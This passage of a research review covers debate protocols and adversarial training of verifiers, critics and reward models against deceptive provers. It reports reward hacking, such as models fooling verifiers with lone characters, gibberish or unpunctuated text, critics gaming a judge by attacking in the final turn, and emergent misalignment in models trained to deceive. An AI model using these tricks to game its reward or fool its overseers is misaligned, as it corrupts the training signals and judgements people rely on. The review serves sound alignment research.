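Suppose a deceptive prover claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both provers that the number isn't prime, but there is no known feasible way to find its factors. The deceptive prover divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One or two of those claims must be false, but the honest prover can only guess which. If it challenges a true claim, it loses. If it guesses correctly, the deceptive prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest prover has to guess again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that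 obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

One solution is to make the prover write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge, but this gives up the efficiency of narrowing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative, prover-estimator debate, no longer asks the honest opponent to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into parts.
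2. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that part, until a human judgement settles the last one.

The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator's probability is, provided the prover correctly said whether it was too high or too low. Before the last step, the protocol measures this error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the claim's parts.

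In a simple case, one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is only 10 points too low, so it earns little. If it obfuscates again at the next level, the error is at most 1 point. An honest prover with a true claim can do better if the estimator gives a low probability to a part the prover knows is true. It can pursue that part down to a human judgement that shows the estimate was wrong. Rewards grow at each level, so the final gain outweighs any earlier losses.

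The guarantee for honest provers mainly assumes that the prover knows the answer to every part the debate might reach and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails.

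Under these assumptions, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. The estimator's errors have to be small compared with this reward, or a dishonest prover could earn as much. To keep them small, the estimator is allowed a multiple of the prover's computation, and in the theorem that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. The factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only if the prover splits claims into very few parts at a time.

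If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest prover loses too. The protocol gives up completeness to protect soundness, since it can't distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. Its soundness also holds only on average over questions, so the estimator could still fail on a particular question. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

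The result concerns debaters that have already learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues point out that a model might avoid trying some arguments in training, such as a good objection it doesn't want people to know about, because success would reinforce them. They know of no reliable way to rule this out. The human judgements at the end of each debate must also be right often enough, or training will reward whatever the judges get wrong.

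## Does the method carry over to critics, step checkers and reward models?

Many models that judge other models' work also supply the reward used to train those models, and a model in training can find a judge's mistakes even if nobody tells it to deceive. Four systems from 2025 therefore train the judge against a player that tries to fool it. The papers report gains for all four, but only one system also trains a helpful player, and only that one was tested without either player.

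### Good test scores, poor resistance

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that compare a model's final answer with the known correct one. The usual rule-based programs miss about 14% of correct answers because those answers are written differently from the reference. For example, a program may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to recheck the answers that a program had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, training raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

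They then used the program and the small model together as the reward for training a larger model on math problems, with GPT-4o grading samples of its answers for comparison. For about 450 iterations, the reward agreed with GPT-4o's grades. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The larger model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The verifier accepted these answers even though it was given the correct ones.

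The same small model worked better as a verifier without the extra training. The larger model averaged 57.3% on six sets of test problems with the untrained verifier, 55.6% with the trained one, and 55.0% with the program alone. When Huang and colleagues tested a range of tricks directly, the trained verifier accepted 35% of wrong answers that opened with a misleading claim to be correct, up from 21.7% before training. But the untrained verifier accepted a lone symbol 23.6% of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger model wasn't strong enough to exploit this weakness.

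Another verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its larger version accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers for each of the six main kinds of trick, and the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grade throughout training. Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning before the verdict therefore matters too, and training against a deceptive prover isn't the only way to make a verifier harder to fool.

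GPT-4o's grades only approximate the truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the requester's role, and a model must explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. The program can work out which features those are because there are only 124,416 possible requests.

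One of their flawed verifiers checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that names all ten always passes. Over 150 training steps, the model went from naming about six features to seven or eight. The verifier's average score for its explanations reached 0.940, while their true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact reward reached a true score of 0.871. But an imperfect verifier didn't always lower the true score, which reached 0.865 with a language-model judge that ranked most explanations correctly.

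For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model in training, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. A repeat on different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that rewards naming everything did damage in all ten repeat runs, but less than half as much as in the original. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters.

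A verifier lacks soundness if it scores wrong answers too highly, and lacks completeness if it scores correct answers too low. If the first error does more damage, that is a good reason to train the verifier against a deceptive prover, which looks for those wrong answers.

### Advice from a helpful or a misleading critic

The closest match to training with two provers is the Critic-Discernment Game of Wang and colleagues. In this game, a solver decides whether to revise its solution without knowing if its critic is helpful or misleading. The helpful critic points out a real error but doesn't correct it, while the misleading critic invents an error in a correct solution.

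In one example, the problem is to count the arrangements of the letters in THAT. The solver answers 24, overlooking the repeated T. The helpful critic points this out, and the solver corrects its answer to 12. In another, the solver correctly calculates the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 as 31/90. The misleading critic claims that this is the wrong kind of average, and the solver accepts the criticism.

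The rewards are simple:

- The solver earns 1 if its final answer is correct, plus a bonus if its first answer was also correct.
- The helpful critic earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes correct.
- The misleading critic earns 1 if a correct answer becomes wrong.

The solver judges objections to its own work instead of judging someone else's answer, but it needs the same two properties as a verifier. It has to accept valid objections and reject invented ones.

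Both critics get the same prompt, which keeps their styles similar. It tells them that the solution is wrong, so the misleading critic starts out looking for an error that isn't there rather than trying to deceive. The solver replies four times to each criticism. A misleading criticism becomes training data only if at least three replies abandon the correct answer, and a helpful one only if at least two replies are correct. The solver itself trains on 10,000 examples each of solving a problem at the first attempt, rejecting a false criticism and correcting a real error, so it learns equally often from the two critics.

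After two rounds, the solver, Llama-3.1-8B, resisted an early version of the misleading critic 56.3% of the time, up from 24.0%. On tasks without a critic, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.7% on competition problems and from 55.4% to 67.5% in judging single steps in solutions to such problems.

The first round barely changed this model's problem-solving, and Wang and colleagues attribute the later gains to a stronger misleading critic. Stronger deception may not help every solver, though. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved its accuracy on competition problems from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round, then fell to 56.1% in the second.

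### Planted errors in single steps

Other systems use a step checker, which judges a solution one step at a time so that a solver can abandon a bad line of reasoning early. Training one requires steps labelled right or wrong, but there is no answer key for steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), and Juneja and colleagues both use a generator to rewrite correct steps as wrong ones, and then have to confirm that each rewritten step is wrong.

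Chen and colleagues test whether a planted error leads to a wrong final answer. In the paint problem, for example, one step divides 1,150 by 400 to get 2.875, and the generator might change the result to 3.25. A model then finishes the solution several times from each version. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the correct answer, $75, and none of the attempts from the altered step do.

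This test doesn't need human labels, but it depends on the model that finishes the solution. It excludes errors that model can recover from, and it could count a correct but confusing step as wrong if the model always went wrong afterwards. Juneja and colleagues instead use a program that compares the altered step with the original, checking things like algebra, numerical values and units, so the accuracy of their labels depends on the program's rules.

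The two generators also have slightly different rewards:

| What the generator writes | Chen and colleagues | Juneja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the checker misses | +1 | +1 |
| An error that the checker catches | −1 | 0 |
| A step that doesn't count as an error | −1 | −1 |

Neither system has a helpful player. Chen and colleagues take their correct steps from solutions by three ordinary language models, which are not rewarded for making the steps easy to check. Juneja and colleagues take theirs from reference solutions to competition problems. These steps make up half of the checker's training data, and errors from current and past versions of the generator make up the other half.

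Chen and colleagues started with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and taught each its role from examples before the game began. On ProcessBench, a set of steps labelled by people, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. The results on two other sets show where the gains came from. PRM800K contains mostly short reasoning, while DeltaBench contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1:

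| Critic | PRM800K: right steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: right steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On short reasoning, the critic caught more errors after round 1 but also rejected more correct steps, and round 2 restored the balance. On long reasoning, it ended the game catching fewer errors than at the start but accepting far more correct steps, and its average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%.

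Chen and colleagues also let solvers retry any step the critic rejected. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on competition problems from 47.0% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 78.0% to 83.0%. An existing step checker trained on human labels did about as well with these two solvers, at 54.6% and 82.8%. But with a third solver, which reasons at greater length, accuracy was 92.3% with the new critic and 84.2% with the existing checker.

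Juneja and colleagues' generator made subtler errors as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. An odd roll doubles all the odd numbers, and an even roll halves all the even ones. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the next roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it took a simple average of the two and got 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because the first roll is twice as likely to be even as odd.

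Juneja and colleagues compared their checker with ReST-MCTS, which learns from steps labelled by searching through possible solutions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, accuracy on olympiad problems was 90.4% with their checker and 84.7% with ReST-MCTS, but both reached 91.0% on problems like those in training. They report an average gain of 3.4 points across all solvers and problem sets. This seems too high, because the averages they report for one solver differ by 12.6 points, while the two checkers' results for that solver differ by at most 6.4 points on any problem set. A plain average of the individual results gives a gain of 2.3 points.

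The checker also worked as a training reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on competition problems after training with it, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS checker and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone. The rewards based on the two checkers also depended on whether the final answer was correct, which limited how much Gemma could gain by fooling the checkers.

The new checker still missed solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as using the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from one term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator struggled to produce this kind of error, so the checker had little chance to learn to catch it.

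### Reward models without an answer key

Open-ended requests to a chatbot have no correct answer against which to check a response. A reward model scores the responses instead, and an attacker needs some other way to know that a highly scored response is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the target's score for a response and R₂ the second model's score, the attacker's reward is

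R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12,

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to that request. Otherwise, the attacker gets a large penalty. Suppose λ is 10. A response that both models give a score of 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18, while one that scores 1 with the target and −1.5 with the second model earns 1 + 15 = 16. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that only the target likes.

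Disagreement between two reward models isn't always a sign of a bad response. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05). For the attacker's responses, where the disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Bukharin and colleagues therefore keep only those of the attacker's responses with unusually high disagreement. The method can't detect responses that both models overrate.

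They attacked three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of the attacker's pairs, human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse. Training a chatbot for too long against the same reward models succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the request, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

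To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs of responses to its training data. In each pair, the rejected response is an attack and the preferred one is an above-average response from an ordinary chatbot. This setup also lacks a helpful player, since the chatbot isn't trained to produce the preferred responses. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

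Chatbots could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before their responses became worse than at the start. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. As with Huang and colleagues' verifier, the fixed test score gave little indication of how well the model would withstand being trained against.

### How much does each player add?

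Wang and colleagues are the only ones to remove each player in turn. They averaged seven results, covering problem-solving, error detection, rechecking and long reasoning. The table also gives the rechecking results, which measure the net effect on accuracy when the solver checks its own answer again:

| Training | Average of seven results | Rechecking, school arithmetic | Rechecking, competition problems |
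|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both critics | 45.5 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Misleading critic only | 43.9 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Helpful critic only | 44.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| The solver's own correct answers, no critics | 43.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

Removing the helpful critic lowers the score by 1.6 points and removing the misleading one lowers it by 1.4, so each critic alone gives about half of the full gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver with only one critic learns to rely on criticism too much or to ignore it altogether. The drop in rechecking on competition problems fits that explanation, and the pattern resembles the failure of a verifier with only one prover.

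The differences are small, however. On the 500 competition problems, the solver gets three fewer answers right when the misleading critic is removed. The average also combines different measures, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. More importantly, none of the seven results measures resistance to deception, so they can't show whether the helpful critic makes the solver harder to mislead.

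The other systems offer only indirect comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' first round, the generator had learned to plant errors from examples but had not yet trained against the critic. Training on these errors raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 70.8% to 76.8%. In the second round, after the generator had trained against the critic, accuracy rose to 77.7%. So 6.0 of the 6.9 points came before the generator had adapted to the critic. Adaptation may have mattered more on PRM800K, where the second round brought 3.0 of the 4.8 points. But that round also doubled the training data, which could explain some of its gain.

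Training against a badly matched generator can lower a critic's accuracy. In another version of round 2, the generator faced the improved critic and won only 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered accuracy on ProcessBench to 72.0%. The same generator won 32.5% of the time against the original critic, and training on those games led to the 77.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic learned little from an opponent it could beat so easily, though overfitting may also have contributed.

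Juneja and colleagues' results give more support to training against an adaptive opponent. They compared their checker with one labelled "Hard Neg.", which presumably learned from a fixed set of difficult errors. Their checker beat it by an average of 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with another. They also adapted Bukharin and colleagues' method to single steps, and it did worse than "Hard Neg." with both solvers. This is only weak evidence against the original method, because they had to change it considerably.

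Their only formal ablations remove two techniques that stabilise training. Average accuracy across three problem sets fell from 84.7% to 80.4% without a bonus for varied output, and to 78.7% with a standard optimiser instead of one designed for games. Both results are below the ReST-MCTS checker's 81.3% average on the same sets, so an adaptive opponent is no advantage if training is unstable.

Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with *RRM*, which adds responses to unrelated requests as rejected examples. RRM was a strong alternative, but chatbot training was much more stable with the attacker's examples, which suggests that searching for weaknesses helps more than extra data alone. The chatbot was best with about 1,000 attack pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

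## What does the method need, and what does it cost?

Training a verifier with both helpful and deceptive provers requires questions with known answers. It can also make the helpful prover less accurate, and it produces a model trained to mislead others.

### Known answers

The answer key provides the verifier's labels and determines whether each prover's solution fits its role. Without knowing that Tom and Jerry owe $75 each, nobody could say which solution should earn the helpful prover a reward. Kim and Lee also show the right answer to the deceptive prover. Hammond and Adam-Day took their labels from test cases, and each program with a planted bug had to fail at least one.

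The verifier needs an answer key only during training, and can then judge new problems without one. That is enough if the new problems resemble the training problems, but people most need help with questions that nobody can answer for them, such as whether a long piece of research is sound. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where answers are too hard or expensive to collect. The method also needs a prover that can put its reasons into words. They give face recognition as an example of a task where this is difficult, because people find it easy but can't readily explain how they do it.

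One workaround is to train on subjects with known answers and hope the skill transfers to other subjects. Kirchner and colleagues expect a varied set of subjects to help, but they trained only on school arithmetic and didn't test transfer. A verifier that has learned to check division may not get better at noticing a misquoted law.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained to convince a language-model judge earned similar rewards on new problems and on its training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward depended on the true answers. Learning to convince the judge therefore generalised better than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has similar weaknesses on every question. All the problems were mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether this pattern holds across subjects. If it does, a deceptive prover's tricks could transfer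 more easily than the knowledge needed to catch its errors. But a verifier that overcomes a general weakness in one subject should also benefit in others.

### Consistency instead of an answer key

Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using consistency as a signal when some answers have no trusted label. For example, a model could solve the paint problem 100 times. If 60 attempts give $75 and 25 give $100, training would treat $75 as correct.

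Treating the most common answer as correct works as long as that answer is right. Suppose that on a harder problem, 30 attempts are right and 45 make the same mistake. The mistake then gets labeled correct, so the helpful prover earns its reward by defending it, and the deceptive prover can earn one by defending the right answer.

More training wouldn't fix this. The proof that an equilibrium is complete and sound uses only the labels, so it also holds when the labels are the majority's answers. The verifier at equilibrium would then accept the majority's answer and reject every other answer, including the correct one when the majority is wrong. It would be most vulnerable to common mistakes, which are also the easiest for a deceptive prover to find.

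Agreement between different models has the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues' 2025 attack relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it couldn't detect bad responses that both models overrated.

### Rewards for persuasiveness alone

If provers are rewarded only for being convincing, their rewards don't require an answer key, but the verifier's training still does. Kirchner and colleagues' version without roles still used labelled solutions to train each new verifier. An existing judge's verdicts could replace those labels, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that judges who heard only one side mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. That is the worst kind of error here, because the judge would label the deceptive prover's most convincing wrong solutions as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept them.

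Other experiments keep the judge frozen and train only the models whose arguments it judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used true answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued. Adding a critic raised the peak only slightly but kept accuracy near it for much longer. This matters because, without true answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

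The true answers also helped the researchers choose between designs. One alternative showed the judge two solutions and rewarded whichever the judge preferred. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, even though seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one should make a judge harder to fool. In preliminary trials, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Someone applying the method to a subject without an answer key would have to assume that design choices made on mathematics problems suit that subject too.

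Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found less need to train the critic. They had models write several responses to coding tasks, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, and kept the ones that did best with the judge. This raised accuracy, and more rounds of debate reduced overfitting to the judge, but optimising the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference. A fixed critic may have been enough because choosing among responses a model already writes is less likely to produce new tricks than training is.

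A solver can also improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, even though the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. These preliminary results, from a single random seed, are fairly encouraging for training a better solver but not for relying on the judge.

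In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared persuasion with truth as a goal. Models argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers evolved the prompts that told the models how to argue, and left the models' weights unchanged. In one condition they kept prompts that helped models win debates, and in the other they kept prompts that helped pairs of models lead the judge to the right answer. The gap between accuracy on training and test questions was up to 13.94% smaller with persuasion, and test accuracy was as high or higher.

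In an example run of 20 generations, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the run, but strategies based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason to run such experiments longer before relying on persuasion as a substitute for known answers.

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check afterwards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* leaves open whether the benefits of debate training extend to questions without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is flattering or only plausible.

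### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved about 60% of school arithmetic problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to get correct answers. They call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

In Kirchner and colleagues' method, the prover's working is also its argument to the verifier. Trying several approaches may help the prover find the answer, but it makes the solution harder to follow. The researchers suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a clear proof, so the loss they measured may be larger than necessary. They also worry that rewarding a model for how its working looks could teach it to hide its intentions.

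Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier. In its helpful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its deceptive role, it argues for any wrong answer.

Their theorem resembles Kirchner and colleagues'. If the verifier commits to its rule first, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when the system is complete and sound and the helpful translator always keeps the solver's answer. The helpful translator can't gain by correcting a wrong answer from the solver, because its answer would no longer match the solver's. At equilibrium, the system is therefore exactly as accurate as the solver.

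The results on 1,024 test problems were close to this:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the loss of accuracy was about one problem. This is good evidence that a translator can preserve answers. But the 35-point gap between the two methods probably overstates the legibility tax. In this comparison, the original method started with a model that could solve fewer than 10% of the problems and had to learn arithmetic and persuasion at the same time. Kirchner and colleagues' prover was already fairly good at arithmetic. Starting the original method from the trained solver would be fairer. Kim and Lee also say that some of the loss may have come from giving the prover no room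 to reason before it wrote its proof.

### What the translator leaves out

Kim and Lee reward the translator for keeping the solver's answer, but not for keeping the solver's reasoning. They prompt it to keep the reasoning too, but it could still invent a different argument for the same answer. That is acceptable if the user only wants to check the answer, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the solver reached it, or whether the solver guessed.

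When the solver is wrong, a clear rewrite should expose the mistake, but the reward doesn't encourage this. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores within each group of four rewrites, so the penalty for an above-average score on a wrong answer can't be more than about 1.7. The penalty for a below-average score is 2. The translator is therefore penalized least for a score just above average, and more if it makes the verifier more doubtful.

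The experiment used only small models and no human raters, so it doesn't show that the translations are easier for people to check. A preliminary trial with an even smaller verifier produced little visible improvement in legibility.

In the example about library books, the translator left out the final addition that the trained solver had shown, so the translation was harder to check than the original. The solver's solution was already readable, unlike the almost unintelligible solutions that Kirchner and colleagues got by training for correct answers alone. A better test of the translator would use solutions that people can't follow.

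Many newer models reason privately before they write a reply. The solver in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did this, and the judge saw only the reply. When the researchers asked the solver to reply in short numbered steps that would be easier to check, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. Private reasoning may therefore reduce the legibility tax without removing it.

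Training against an opponent also takes longer. In the same experiment, adding the critic meant cutting the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to solve problems.

### A model trained to mislead

Hammond and Adam-Day point out in their ethics statement that this kind of training relies at least partly on teaching a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier. They warn that training AI systems to be as persuasive as possible could lead to people being manipulated, even if the systems practise only on other AI systems.

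Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their deceptive prover, which writes errors that are hard to spot, could tamper with solutions to give critics practice. Chen and colleagues and Juneja and colleagues have trained generators that already do a similar job by planting errors. The same skill is dangerous because the errors that give critics good practice are also ones that people may miss.

If the deceptive prover is a separate model, its developer can delete it or restrict access to it after training. Kirchner et al. and Kim and Lee use one model for both roles, so the model that later helps users has also been trained to deceive. This makes it important to know whether the model deceives only when assigned the deceptive role.

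The closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A common remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers explicitly instruct the model to produce the bad behaviour during training, and they leave that instruction out afterwards. The deceptive prover is similarly prompted to write wrong solutions during training, and that prompt is absent when people use the model.

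Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this remedy by training models on 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The training instruction told the models to answer trivia incorrectly but to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They asked the trained models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. With the training instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time when trained on another model's answers and about 12% when trained on its own. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the instruction asked for right answers instead.

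That last result is encouraging because a deceptive prover also learns from its own attempts. But another model, Qwen3-32B, didn't reliably benefit from training on answers it wrote itself.

A shared prover also spends half its training in the helpful role. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good behaviour into the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, which resembled the training data. With the same template, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

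A prover's prompts could contain similar cues. Kim and Lee's helpful and deceptive prompts both ask for a clear, step-by-step solution and mention a verifier. The helpful prompt may be fairly safe, because the model is trained to answer it with honest solutions. A different prompt that happens to resemble the deceptive one could be riskier, and standard tests might not include it.

Other studies suggest that bad behaviour is hard to contain. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that misaligned data elicited dishonesty even when it made up just 1% of the fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to set a clearer boundary. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that bad behaviour belongs only in a "quarantine" context, marked by a new token. They then trained it to give risky advice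 in that context.

Outside the context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same later training but hadn't read the documents. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%. The marker helped, but prompts similar to those in training still brought out more bad behaviour. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

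None of these models was a deceptive prover. Wrong solutions to arithmetic problems are milder than dangerous advice or insecure code, so the effect on a shared prover could be much smaller. A direct test would compare a shared prover's honesty before and after training, both on ordinary questions and on prompts similar to those used for the deceptive role.

A role's reward can also matter more than its instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one version of the critic was told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge rejected them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved like a critic told to attack. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly, because that was the easier way to convince the judge. Calling a prover "helpful" therefore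 doesn't keep it honest. When its reward is based on known answers, it can't earn more by convincing the verifier of something false. If developers instead reward it only for being persuasive, it may learn to mislead too.

Using separate weights for the two roles would keep the deceptive training from affecting the helpful prover. Two full models need twice the memory, but Kim and Lee trained only a small add-on to their model, and a separate add-on for each role would need little extra memory. Prompting an ordinary model to deceive, as in Zhang and colleagues' stress test, avoids the deceptive training, but such a prover doesn't learn from the verifier's responses.
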